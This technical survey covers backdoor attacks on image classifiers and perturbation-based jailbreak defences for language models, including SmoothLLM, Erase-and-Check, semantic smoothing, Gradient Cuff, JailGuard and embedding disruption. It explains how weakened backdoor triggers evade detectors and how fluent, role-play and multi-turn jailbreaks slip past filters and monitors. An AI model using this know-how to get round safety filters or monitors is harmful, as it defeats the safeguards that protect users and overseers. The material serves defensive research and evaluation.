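Guo and colleagues list a high success rate and normal performance on clean inputs as the two main goals of a backdoor attack. In *Low-ASR Backdoors* (August 2026), Riaz and Yu questioned whether attackers need a high success rate. They weakened the link between the trigger and the attacker's category so that the trigger worked on only a small share of images, while accuracy on clean images remained largely unchanged.

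With an ordinary backdoor, the entropies of triggered images were close to zero, as STRIP requires. Weakening the triggers made these entropies overlap with those of clean images. The weakened triggers lost their effect quickly as the perturbation grew stronger, which corresponds to a low q in the formula above. Riaz and Yu support this with plots of the entropies that show a large overlap, but they report no detection rate at a fixed number of false alarms, so the exact loss in detection is unknown.

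Mild perturbations had little effect on the images that did activate the backdoor. Riaz and Yu reduced the colour depth and then blurred the images, as a detector of adversarial images might. This restored the correct label for 80% of adversarial images but only 0.05% of the images with the weakened trigger. Like ordinary images, the images with the weakened trigger are stable under mild perturbation and unstable under strong perturbation, so they may pass both kinds of detector.

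This makes the attack less convenient. If a trigger works on 5% of images, the attacker must try about 20 on average to find one that succeeds. An attacker who supplied the model and kept a copy can test images privately and submit only the one that works. Even when the trigger fails, its remaining influence makes the search easier. A gradient-based attack needed about two steps to move these failed images into the attacker's category, compared with about 30 for ordinary images on a clean model.

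Not every attacker can work this way. Someone who only contributed poisoned training data may have no copy of the finished model to test. Someone who triggers the backdoor by wearing a pair of glasses in front of a camera can't choose the exact image in advance, and would fail most of the time. The search also assumes that the deployed model behaves like the private copy, which may no longer be true if the customer has trained the deployed model further.

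Riaz and Yu also tested three methods that inspect the model itself, and all three missed the weakened backdoors. One of them, FreeEagle, looks for unusual internal activity linked to one category. Its score for a CIFAR-10 model fell from 2.511 with the ordinary backdoor to 0.219 with the weakened one, well below its threshold of 1. Riaz and Yu suggest that future detectors search for hidden traces of the trigger instead of its effect on the output. They did not test methods that amplify parameters, so it is unclear whether those would do better.

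In their survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recommend combining several layers of defence and note that triggers tailored to each input can evade perturbation-based detectors. To guard against tampering with the model itself, they call for checks on where it came from and whether anyone has altered it. Those checks matter most against a weakened trigger, because the attacker who benefits from it is usually the supplier.

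## Filtering jailbreaks by altering the prompt and taking a vote

SmoothLLM, a jailbreak filter by Robey and colleagues, scrambles some characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the replies. Other filters erase or rewrite parts of the prompt instead. These filters have worked well against optimised suffixes, but much less well against fluent jailbreaks, which are written in ordinary sentences.

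Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), distinguishes token-level jailbreaks, which are optimised strings such as GCG's suffixes, from prompt-level jailbreaks, which are readable prompts that persuade or deceive the model. Attackers can automate both. In the PAIR attack, one language model writes a candidate prompt, receives the target's reply and a score, and revises the prompt, often succeeding within twenty queries.

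### How SmoothLLM handles a prompt

1. Make N copies of the prompt.
2. In each copy, change a fraction q of the characters at random. The changes can fall anywhere, because the filter doesn't know whether the prompt has a suffix or where it starts.
3. Get the model's reply to each copy and pass it to the judge.
4. Take a majority vote over the judge's outputs. A tie counts as no jailbreak.
5. Return a reply chosen at random from those that agree with the vote.

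If the model refuses seven of ten altered copies and complies with three, the user receives one of the seven refusals. Robey and colleagues tried three ways of changing characters. A swap replaces each chosen character with a random one, an insertion adds a random character after each chosen one, and a patch replaces a consecutive run of characters.

The judge in the GCG tests counted any reply without a stock phrase, such as an apology, as a jailbreak. When q was 20%, the model sometimes replied that the prompt made no sense, and the judge counted this as a jailbreak too. With only a few copies, more scrambling could therefore raise the measured attack success rate.

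### What the vote does to the odds

Let α be the probability that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. Since the filter alters each copy independently, the probability that exactly t of the N copies fail is the number of ways to choose those t copies, multiplied by the probability of each such outcome. The defence succeeds if at least half of them fail:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_{N/2 \,\le\, t \,\le\, N} \frac{N!}{t!\,(N-t)!}\; \alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

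With ten copies, five refusals are enough. The formula gives these chances of success:

| Chance that one copy fails to jailbreak (α) | 2 copies | 10 copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.99 | Over 0.9999 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.15 | Under 0.0001 |

Voting over more altered copies makes the defence more reliable if the model refuses most of them, but makes a jailbreak almost certain if it complies with most. Two copies do comparatively well at α = 0.3 because ties favour the defender, so the attack has to succeed on both.

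### k-instability

To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the jailbreak fails if at least k of the suffix's characters differ from the original and succeeds otherwise. They then only need to count how many of the random changes land in the suffix.

Suppose the prompt has n characters, of which s belong to the suffix, and the filter swaps r characters in all. The number of swaps that land in the suffix follows a hypergeometric distribution, the same one that gives the number of red balls in a handful drawn from a bag. A swap also has a 1 in v chance of picking the character that was already there, where v is the size of the alphabet. Together these give

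$$\alpha = \sum_{i=k}^{\min(r,\,s)} \frac{\binom{s}{i}\binom{n-s}{r-i}}{\binom{n}{r}} \;\sum_{j=k}^{i} \binom{i}{j}\,\frac{(v-1)^{j}}{v^{i}}$$

The first fraction is the chance that exactly i swaps land in the suffix, and the inner sum is the chance that at least k of those actually change a character.

Robey and colleagues' paper mistakenly uses the number of swaps here instead of the suffix length in the first binomial coefficient. For example, if three of a prompt's four characters belong to the suffix and the filter swaps one, the swap lands in the suffix with probability 3/4, but their formula gives 1/4. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) use the correct count in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*.

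For a 240-character prompt that includes a 100-character suffix, with a 100-character alphabet and k = 6, swapping 10% of the prompt changes 24 characters, about ten of them in the suffix on average. α is then about 0.98, and a vote over ten copies almost never fails. Swapping 5% changes only about five suffix characters, so α drops to 0.37 and the vote succeeds 28% of the time. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on knowing k, which the defender has to estimate from known attacks.

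### SmoothLLM's results

GCG suffixes jailbroke two open models from 2023, Vicuna in 98% of attempts and Llama 2 in 51%. SmoothLLM brought both rates below 1% when it used character swaps and more than six copies of the prompt. Even with two copies and 10% of characters swapped, it reduced the rates to 13.9% for Vicuna and 3.1% for Llama 2.

Some of the main results use the best combination of N and q from a range of settings, which a defender wouldn't know in advance. A separate test fixed N at 10 and q at 5%. GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 58% to 1%, but PAIR's fell only from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4. PAIR's readable prompts were less fragile than GCG's suffixes even in the original experiments.

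Scrambling also hurts performance on ordinary requests. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, using 20 copies with 5% swaps lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 64.3%, while patches lowered it to 70.3%.

To avoid this loss, Robey and colleagues suggest sometimes returning the model's answer to the unaltered prompt. Their written rule does so when the vote finds no jailbreak, which is unsafe if the prompt has a fragile suffix. The attack fails on the altered copies, so the vote finds no jailbreak, and the user receives the answer to the original prompt, on which the attack still works. An implementation of this variant should return a refusal whenever most of the copies produced one.

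### Allowing some altered suffixes to survive

Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested whether real attacks are k-unstable, using GCG and PAIR on 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. The success rate decayed roughly exponentially as more characters were changed, rather than dropping to zero at a particular number, and a few attacks still worked after many changes.

Their certificate replaces k-instability with a weaker condition. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if, after at least k of its characters change, the jailbreak still works with probability at most ε. If X is the number of altered characters in the suffix, then

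$$\alpha \ge (1-\varepsilon)\, P(X \ge k)$$

and the same voting formula applies. Setting ε to zero recovers the original assumption.

For GCG on Llama 2 with swaps, they fitted the attack's success rate after k changes as 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, which first falls below 5% at k = 6. For the 240-character prompt above, with 10% swaps, this makes α at least 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93. They suggest ten copies for a 95% chance that the defense succeeds, but two would be enough, since 1 − 0.07² is more than 0.99.

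Patches give a weaker guarantee. The fitted curve for patches levels off at 4.3% and first falls below 5% at k = 28. A patch covering 10% of this prompt is only 24 characters long, so it can't meet the condition.

The new condition also has a weakness, because the measured success rate is an average over many suffixes. An average of 5% could mean that every suffix survives 5% of the time, in which case voting blocks nearly all of them. Or it could mean that 5% of suffixes survive every time, and adding more copies wouldn't block those. Testing each suffix repeatedly would show which is true. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the filter, and they warn that their fitted curves may not apply to other models or attacks.

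### Erasing tokens and checking what remains

Erase-and-Check, from *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), does not assume that adversarial prompts are fragile. It uses a separate safety filter that labels a prompt harmful or safe. It checks the whole prompt, then removes up to d tokens from the end, one at a time, and checks again after each removal. If the filter labels any version harmful, Erase-and-Check blocks the prompt.

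If an attacker adds a 15-token suffix to a harmful request and d is 20, the original request remains after 15 removals. If the filter classifies that request as harmful, the procedure blocks the attack, whatever the suffix contains. The procedure therefore detects harmful requests with suffixes of up to d tokens at least as often as the filter detects the same requests without suffixes.

That rate was 92% on 520 harmful requests with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 requests with DistilBERT, a much smaller classifier trained for the task. When d was 20, the Llama 2 version let through 97% of safe prompts and the DistilBERT version let through 98%.

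The same argument applies to tokens inserted elsewhere in the prompt, but the procedure must then check many more versions. For a 100-token prompt, suffix removal with d = 20 produces 20 shortened versions. Removing every block of up to 20 tokens produces 1,810, and removing every set of up to three scattered tokens produces 166,750.

Each extra version the filter checks adds another chance of a false alarm. If each version had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged, about 2% of safe prompts would fail the suffix check and about 84% would fail the block check. In practice the versions overlap, so their errors aren't independent. Kumar and colleagues also trained DistilBERT on shortened safe prompts, and it still passed 98.3% of safe prompts in the block test.

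A variant reduces computation by checking only a random 30% of the shortened prompts. It detected more than 90% of harmful prompts with 20-token suffixes optimised to evade the filter, while the filter alone detected none. The variant loses the guarantee, because it may skip the shortened prompt that matches the original request.

### Rewriting the prompt

Swapping characters makes a harmless question harder to understand. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) replaces these swaps with rewrites meant to preserve the meaning. The model corrects the spelling, changes verbs to the past tense, substitutes synonyms, or translates, summarises, paraphrases or reformats the prompt. The filter then takes a vote over the replies, as SmoothLLM does.

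A small network learned to choose the rewrites for each prompt. It favours summarising and reformatting for jailbreaks, and spelling or tense changes for harmless requests. A summary can remove a fictional setting that helped the attack, while a spelling correction barely changes a well-written request.

Ji and colleagues tested Vicuna on jailbreak prompts for 50 harmful requests, all prepared against the undefended model. Semantic smoothing reduced the success rate from 100% to 2% for GCG, 20% for PAIR and 26% for AutoDAN, which evolves handwritten jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. SmoothLLM with swaps left PAIR at 46% and AutoDAN at 56%. Semantic smoothing also preserved Vicuna's ability to follow instructions much better. In an instruction-following test, Vicuna satisfied 46.8% of the constraints with no defence, 44.2% with semantic smoothing and 18.7% with swaps.

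Semantic smoothing has no robustness certificate, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that it relies heavily on the model being defended. That model has to rewrite the attack faithfully enough to expose the request and then recognise the request as harmful. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) raises the related concern that if a defence uses a second model for rewriting or judging, that model may also need protection.

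Rewriting a prompt can also fail to remove the attack. When Vicuna paraphrased 100 prompts with GCG suffixes, it turned the apparent nonsense into a recognisable instruction in 83 of them, such as a request for a particular output format, and dropped the suffix in the other 17. Some token-level jailbreaks may therefore work partly through their meaning, which a good paraphrase preserves.

### Scrambling first and rewriting afterwards

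*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, May 2026) combines the two kinds of change. It randomly changes characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then has the copy rewritten using the same seven operations as semantic smoothing. The first step breaks fragile strings, and the second turns the damaged text back into text the model can understand. If most copies lead to a refusal, the user gets one of those refusals. Otherwise, the model answers the original prompt, so the changes don't introduce errors into the answer.

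Lin and colleagues prove that N copies succeed with probability at least 1 − ε if the single-copy refusal rate satisfies

$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}}$$

For ten copies and a 95% success rate, this requires α to be at least 0.89. Under the exact binomial formula, an α of about 0.70 is enough, so the condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. More importantly, the condition doesn't show that α is high for any particular attack.

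To connect α to the amount of scrambling, they assume that α rises by at least L for each unit increase in q. They call L a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change, and their argument needs a minimum rate of change. For a prompt that survives scrambling, α may have no such minimum rate, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply.

Their main tests used attacks prepared against the undefended model, though they also aimed PAIR at the defended one. On Qwen2.5, the newest of the four models, the main results were:

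| Defence | GCG success | PAIR success | AutoDAN-Turbo success | Accuracy at following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4% | 32% | 60% | 61.6% |
| Erase-and-Check | 10.3% | 6% | 34% | 34.4% |
| SmoothLLM | 12.0% | 24% | 53% | 31.3% |
| Semantic smoothing | 2.4% | 14% | 46% | 56.2% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify | 1.0% | 10% | 38% | 58.0% |

Disrupt-and-rectify best balanced blocking attacks with remaining useful, though Erase-and-Check blocked more of the readable attacks. Disrupt-and-rectify's improvement over SmoothLLM probably comes mostly from rewriting, because semantic smoothing alone achieved much of it. AutoDAN-Turbo, which combines persuasive strategies, still succeeded in 38% of attempts.

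### An audit with fluent jailbreaks

In *Breaking the Assumptions* (August 2026), Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested such filters on 100 fluent jailbreaks, including role-play and hypothetical scenarios. They collected most of the prompts from more than 40 public sources and ran the tests on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Before looking at the results, they wrote down each defence's main assumption and the pattern they expected if fluent prompts violated it.

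SmoothLLM used ten copies with 10% swaps, and semantic smoothing used seven rewrites. The audit also included self-denoised smoothing, which hides 30% of the tokens and asks the model to fill them in, and a perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model finds improbable. The attack success rates were:

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Semantic smoothing | Self-denoised | Perplexity filter |
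|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 0% | 4% | 11% | 1.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 20% | 32% | 36% | 11% |
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 43% | 62.5% | 28% | 52% |
| OLMo-3.1 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 13.3% | 15.2% | 13.16% | 16.0% | 10.7% | 11.5% |

No defence helped consistently. The mean for Erase-and-Check was 13.16% whether it removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt (about 198 tokens at 50%). The erased versions of each prompt were either all safe or all unsafe, as Pratap and colleagues had predicted for attacks with no removable suffix. The perplexity score flagged no prompts in 3,000 records.

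They also split harmful requests across four turns and had a monitor check the conversation after each turn. These attacks succeeded 42.1% of the time, and the monitor flagged only 12.1% of the successful ones. DeepSeek-r1, which had refused all single-turn jailbreaks when undefended, complied in 75.7% of these conversations.

### Why a fluent jailbreak is not fragile

An optimised suffix depends on an exact sequence of tokens, but a fluent prompt conveys its meaning through many partly redundant words. People and capable models can both understand "plexse book a tabke for two". A long role-play prompt may mention its setting, roles and rules several times, so changing one character in ten leaves the scenario intact.

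In terms of k-instability, the whole prompt counts as the suffix, and k may be larger than the number of characters the filter changes. If it is, the certificate guarantees nothing. The result then depends on how often the model refuses slightly misspelled versions of the request, and the vote amplifies that tendency.

Erasure fails for a similar reason. Deleting the end of a role-play prompt leaves its opening, which may already contain the whole deception, and further deletions may never leave a plain harmful request for the filter to recognise. Paraphrasing is meant to preserve meaning, so it also preserves these attacks, which work through their meaning. A summary helps only if it happens to drop the misleading frame and keep the harmful request.

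Scrambling could also make a model more compliant. Pratap and colleagues suggest that it disrupts the surface wording that the model learned to refuse, but leaves the meaning clear enough to answer. Voting would magnify even a small effect. If the model's refusal rate on a single copy fell from 0.6 to 0.4, the chance that a vote over ten copies produced a refusal would fall from 83% to 37%. They predict that more scrambling would increase the harm for models with a refusal rate near 50%, but they haven't tested this.

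Phi-4's results partly fit this explanation. All three defences that alter its prompts raised the attack success rate, while the two that only block prompts lowered it. Granite 4.1's results don't fit, since SmoothLLM and self-denoised smoothing lowered its attack success rate.

### How much weight the audit can bear

Four of the six models refused every prompt even without a defence, so they couldn't show any improvement. All the evidence of benefit comes from Phi-4 and Granite 4.1. Erase-and-Check lowered the average for these two from 40% to 31.5%, but small increases on three other models offset most of this drop in the overall mean.

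Those increases are puzzling because Erase-and-Check, as Kumar and colleagues designed it, blocks some prompts and passes the rest to the chatbot unchanged, so it can't make a model more compliant. Yet DeepSeek-r1's attack success rate rose from 0% to 11%. Random variation between runs or a difference in the audit's procedure could explain this. The audit also counts 91 jailbreaks as missed even though every erased version was unsafe, whereas the published rule blocks a prompt if the filter flags any version.

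The rise from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM is weaker evidence of harm than it first appears. It is statistically significant on its own (p ≈ 0.03), but Pratap and colleagues compared 30 combinations of model and defence without correcting for multiple comparisons, and we would expect one or two of these to cross the usual 5% threshold by chance. Repeating the same prompts several times, with and without the filter, would show more reliably whether the rise is real.

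Llama Guard, an automated judge, decided which replies were jailbroken, and three people checked only some of its decisions. The prompts were fixed in advance, so the audit doesn't measure what an attacker could achieve by adapting to each filter (a later section covers such tests).

Several of these failures lie outside what the defences promised. Robey and colleagues describe k-instability as a simplifying assumption about suffix attacks and suggest semantic rewriting as a direction for future work. Kumar and colleagues guarantee detection only when an attacker adds a limited number of tokens to a request that the filter already recognises as harmful. Ji and colleagues make no formal guarantee, but they present semantic smoothing as a defence against readable attacks, so the audit's results count more directly against their claims.

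They can also cite published tests against PAIR, in which all these methods blocked many readable prompts. The difference may come from how attackers obtained the prompts. PAIR stops at the first success, so its prompts may only just work, much as a minimal adversarial image lies just past a decision boundary. A jailbreak that circulates publicly has probably worked for many people on several models, so it is more likely to tolerate small changes.

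A defender can check this before deployment by altering a sample of fluent jailbreaks and measuring how often the model refuses a single altered copy. The defender should calculate this rate separately for each prompt, because an average of 70% could hide prompts that the model almost never refuses. For any prompt with a refusal rate below one half, adding more copies to the vote will eventually make the filter worse.

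## Scoring a prompt's instability directly

A vote over altered prompts determines which reply the user receives without measuring how unstable the prompt was. Three other detectors assess the prompt itself. Gradient Cuff measures how far small changes move the model's refusal rate. JailGuard measures how much the replies to altered copies disagree. Embedding disruption searches for a change that makes the model refuse.

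All three methods block flagged prompts and send the rest to the model unaltered, so the alterations used for detection can't spoil ordinary answers. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the language model Vicuna scored 46.2% with Gradient Cuff and 30.3% with SmoothLLM, which scrambles the questions.

### The refusal loss

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, define the refusal loss of a prompt x as the probability that the model does not refuse it:

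$$\phi(x) = 1 - p(x)$$

Here p(x) is the probability that a reply contains a stock refusal phrase such as "I cannot". A loss of 1 means that the model always answers, and a loss of 0 that it always refuses. The detector estimates the loss by running the prompt N times:

$$f(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_i$$

where Y_i is 1 if the i-th reply contains a refusal phrase and 0 otherwise. If the model refuses three times out of ten, f(x) is 0.7.

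Hu and colleagues found that harmful prompts tend to have a lower refusal loss than harmless ones, and that the loss changes more steeply around them. Gradient Cuff therefore has two steps:

1. Run the prompt N times and reject it if f(x) is below 0.5, which means that the model refused more than half the time.
2. Otherwise, estimate the gradient of the loss and reject the prompt if the gradient's length, or norm, is above a threshold.

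The threshold comes from harmless prompts alone. In the main tests, the two steps together could reject at most 5% of them.

### Estimating the gradient from random changes

The detector can't compute the gradient exactly, because a reply either contains a refusal phrase or doesn't. It draws P random vectors u_i instead, with each entry from a standard normal distribution. It adds a small multiple μ of one vector to the embedding of every token in the prompt, measures the loss again, and repeats this for each vector. The estimate is

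$$g(x) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \frac{f(x \oplus \mu u_i) - f(x)}{\mu}\, u_i$$

where ⊕ means adding the same vector to every token. The formula in the paper omits the factor 1/P, but the norms it reports fit only if the factor is there.

Scoring a prompt takes N replies to the original and N to each of its P altered versions, or N(P + 1) in total. With N = P = 10, that is 110 replies. A prompt that fails the first step needs only 10.

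A simpler expression shows what the norm responds to. Let c_i be the change in the loss caused by the i-th vector. Random vectors with d entries are nearly perpendicular to each other when d is large, and their length is about √d, so

$$\lVert g(x) \rVert \approx \frac{\sqrt{d}}{P\mu}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{P} c_i^2}$$

The 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna have embeddings with 4,096 entries. With P = 10 and μ = 0.02, the factor in front of the second square root is 64 / 0.2 = 320.

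Suppose the model always answers a prompt, seven of the ten vectors have no effect, and the other three each raise the refusal rate to 60%. The norm is then about 320 × √(3 × 0.36), or 333. Hu and colleagues' thresholds were 131 for Vicuna and 429 for Llama 2, so the detector would flag this prompt on Vicuna and pass it on Llama 2.

The norm reaches its maximum, 320 × √10 or about 1,012, when every vector completely reverses the model's behaviour. The median for GCG's optimised suffixes on Llama 2 was 1,013, so all ten vectors had the greatest possible effect on at least half of these prompts.

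Chance also contributes to the score, because ten replies give only a rough estimate of a refusal rate. If the model refuses a borderline but harmless request 20% of the time, with or without noise, each squared change still averages 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 10 = 0.032. Together, the ten changes give a norm of about 181, which is above the Vicuna threshold. Hu and colleagues prove that larger values of N and P reduce the estimation error. When they raised the number of runs from 10 to 40, using the extra runs for more random vectors improved detection by 13.7 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points from using them for more replies per vector.

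### What Gradient Cuff detected

The original tests used 100 harmful instructions, each disguised by six attacks, and 100 harmless prompts from a public chatbot site. TAP is a relative of PAIR that explores several rewritings at once. The 2024 results now serve mainly as a historical baseline:

| Prompts | Refused with Llama 2 | Refused with Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98.8% | 89.2% |
| AutoDAN | 84.2% | 49.2% |
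| PAIR | 77.0% | 69.4% |
| TAP | 95.0% | 57.0% |
| Base64 encoding | 80.2% | 100% |
| Translation | 94.6% | 81.1% |
| Average of the six attacks | 88.3% | 74.3% |
| Harmless prompts | 2.2% | 3.4% |

These rates include prompts that passed both steps but that the model then refused anyway, so they overstate how many attacks the detector caught. Vicuna refused 23.3% of the attacks with no detector. Without the gradient step, the average fell to 69.8% on Llama 2 and 29.6% on Vicuna, while false refusals fell only to 1.2% and 0.8%. The gradient step therefore accounted for most of the detector's effect on Vicuna, the less cautious model.

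Later tests on Llama 3 produced conflicting results. *SoK* (2025), a survey and benchmark of jailbreak filters, found that Gradient Cuff let through 5.8% of 1,000 jailbreaks collected from public sources, compared with 26.1% for SmoothLLM. However, Gradient Cuff let through 64.8% of prompts from ActorAttack, which builds up to a harmful request over several turns. It also flagged 8.3% of prompts in AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, the highest rate of any filter in the benchmark.

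Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, compared their own method with Gradient Cuff on the same model, and only 0.33% of the ActorAttack prompts got past Gradient Cuff. They also reported that it had notably high false-alarm rates on several sets of harmless prompts. A stricter threshold could explain both findings, since it would catch more attacks but also block more harmless prompts. Anyone reusing either result needs to know which threshold was used.

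### Comparing the replies with each other

Counting refusals doesn't detect attacks that don't involve a request the model would refuse. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides an instruction in text that the model has to process. A spam filter built on a language model might read a scam message that ends with an unrelated task and answer "not spam".

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JailGuard*, look for disagreement among the replies instead. They expect a small change to break an attack and so change the content of the reply, while replies to a harmless prompt should keep roughly the same meaning. Their detector works as follows:

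1. Make N altered copies of the prompt or image, eight by default, and get a reply to each.
2. Turn each reply into a vector by averaging the vectors of its words, and compute the cosine similarity S_ij of every pair of replies. It is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.
3. Divide each row of the similarity table by its sum. The row for reply i becomes a list Q_i that adds up to 1 and describes how reply i relates to all the others.
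4. Compute the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two such lists differ, for every pair.
5. Flag the input if any divergence reaches the threshold, which is 0.02 for text and 0.025 for images.

The divergence is

$$D_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} Q_i(k)\,\ln\frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)}$$

Suppose the first two of three replies have a similarity of 0.98 with each other and 0.70 with the third. The first row (1, 0.98, 0.70) becomes (0.373, 0.366, 0.261), and the third row (0.70, 0.70, 1) becomes (0.292, 0.292, 0.417). The divergence is about 0.0001 between the first two replies but about 0.05 between the first and third, so the detector flags the prompt.

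If the changes broke the attack in every copy, the model would refuse all of them and the replies would be similar. JailGuard therefore also flags any prompt whose replies all contain a refusal phrase.

A single unusual reply is enough for JailGuard to flag a prompt. Zhang and colleagues describe a jailbreak that still worked in seven of SmoothLLM's eight altered copies, so it passed the majority vote. JailGuard can catch a prompt like this because the one refusal differs greatly from the seven answers.

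### JailGuard's alterations and results

Zhang and colleagues implemented eight ways to alter text and ten ways to alter images. Their default for text uses three of the eight, inserting punctuation in 24% of copies, translating 24% into another language and back, and applying "targeted insertion" to the remaining 52%.

Targeted insertion concentrates the changes where an attack is likely to be. Role-play jailbreaks often repeat the name of a persona or a rule, so the method scores each sentence by how often its words occur in the whole prompt. It then inserts a mask marker after 2.5% of the characters in the three highest-scoring sentences and after 0.5% of the characters in the others. This raised accuracy to 84.73%, from 81.31% with evenly spread insertions.

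The text test used GPT-3.5 and contained 2,000 jailbreaks, 2,000 prompt injections and 6,000 harmless prompts. Zhang and colleagues kept only attacks that had succeeded against the undefended model. JailGuard detected 86.1% of them, with a false-alarm rate of 13.8%. The image test used 400 attacks on MiniGPT-4, which accepts pictures as well as text. Some pictures had adversarial pixel changes and others contained written instructions. JailGuard detected 88.3% of these attacks, and the reported precision implies a false-alarm rate of about 21%.

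These figures are probably somewhat optimistic because Zhang and colleagues chose the thresholds and the mix of alterations using 70% of the data, then reported results for the whole collection. They recommend retuning the detector for each system.

Comparing replies mattered more than the choice of alterations. Replacing the divergence test with a SmoothLLM-style vote on refusal phrases, while keeping the same altered prompts, lowered the detection rate from 86.1% to 41.8%. Much of the loss came from prompt injections, which can fail without producing a refusal.

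Most of JailGuard's errors came from mixing different alterations at random. It would have classified those inputs correctly using a single kind of alteration from the mix. The remaining false alarms were mainly open-ended requests. For example, a prompt asking for chat group names produces different names on every run, even unaltered. JailGuard cannot subtract this ordinary variation. A defender could estimate it by running the unaltered prompt several times, but this requires more queries. The remaining missed attacks were mainly mild requests close to the limit of what the model would answer anyway, such as asking how a fictional character might carry valuables across a border unnoticed.

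### Searching for a refusal

Gradient Cuff and JailGuard choose their perturbations at random. Embedding disruption, which Lin and colleagues published in May 2026, searches for a perturbation that makes the model refuse. It adds noise to a token's embedding and flags the prompt as soon as one attempt produces a refusal. If it reaches its limit on attempts without a refusal, the prompt passes.

Lin and colleagues found that adding noise to embeddings worked better than changing the text or adding noise to the model's deeper layers, where even strong noise rarely caused a refusal. The last token of the prompt was the most effective target, ahead of words that another model had picked out as harmful or fictional. Changing 5, 10 or 20 entries of an embedding was no better than changing one.

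They then collected about 1,000 cases in which noise had caused a refusal, and looked up the vocabulary token closest to each altered embedding. Sometimes the noise was too weak to change the nearest token. In the other cases, the altered embeddings clustered around a few "anchor" tokens with no obvious link to safety. For Qwen2.5, 59% were closest to the token "aquarium". The search uses these anchors in two stages:

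1. Move the chosen token's embedding towards each anchor in turn, and test four points along the way.
2. If the model hasn't refused, try noise strengths at random between −30 and 30. Narrow the range whenever strong noise produces gibberish, and stop when the budget runs out.

The defender has to find the anchors once per model, using 30 jailbreaks that each took about an hour on one graphics card. Anchors from Qwen2.5 also worked on the newer Qwen3, with an 87% success rate.

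The random stage is necessary because refusals and unaffected answers alternate as the noise gets stronger, so a defender can't pick one strength and test each prompt once.

Lin and colleagues tested jailbreaks that had succeeded against the undefended model. I-FSJ fills the prompt with examples of a chatbot complying, and RS is the random suffix search. They counted false alarms on AlpacaEval and on IFEval, a set of 541 instructions with formatting rules.

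| Model | GCG | PAIR | RS | I-FSJ | AutoDAN-Turbo | False alarms, AlpacaEval | False alarms, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna (13 billion parameters) | 99% | 100% | 88% | 100% | 65% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 68% | 1% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 100% | 87% | 98% | 99% | 52% | 0% | 0% |

The figure for PAIR on Llama 2 means little, because PAIR's success rate against that model was 0% in the main test, so there can't have been many successful prompts to detect. Detection is still weakest on AutoDAN-Turbo's persuasive prompts, just as voting filters are weakest on fluent jailbreaks.

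GuardReasoner, a separate model trained to reason about whether a prompt is safe, detected slightly more of these persuasive prompts on Vicuna and Qwen2.5. But it also flagged 38% of AlpacaEval and 24% of IFEval, so embedding disruption offered a much better balance between detection and false alarms. Neither dataset focuses on harmless requests that sound dangerous. OR-Bench, which *SoK* uses, consists of such requests and would be a harder test, because small perturbations to a harmless question about poisons may also lead to refusals.

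### Any refusal, or the average

A detector that averages over random changes estimates how often a change causes a refusal. More attempts make the estimate more precise but don't push it up or down. A search asks whether any change causes a refusal, and the chance of a yes can only grow with more attempts. If each attempt independently causes a refusal with probability p, then

$$P(\text{at least one refusal in } K \text{ attempts}) = 1 - (1-p)^K$$

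For three imaginary prompts, this gives:

| Prompt | Refusals per attempt (p) | Flagged within 8 attempts | Within 50 | Within 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile jailbreak | 10% | 57% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |
| Sturdy jailbreak | 2% | 15% | 64% | 99.8% |
| Harmless prompt | 0.1% | 0.8% | 4.9% | 26% |

A majority vote would miss both jailbreaks because far fewer than half of the altered copies produce a refusal. A search can catch them, but a budget large enough to catch the sturdy jailbreak also flags a quarter of harmless prompts like the third. The anchors are meant to improve the search by raising p for jailbreaks without raising it for harmless prompts.

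Lin and colleagues show that their detection rate reaches about 90% within 50 attempts and keeps rising up to 300, but they don't show how the false-alarm rate changes over that range. Their low false-alarm rates suggest that refusals near ordinary prompts are rare, but a defender who increases the number of attempts has to measure the false-alarm rate again.

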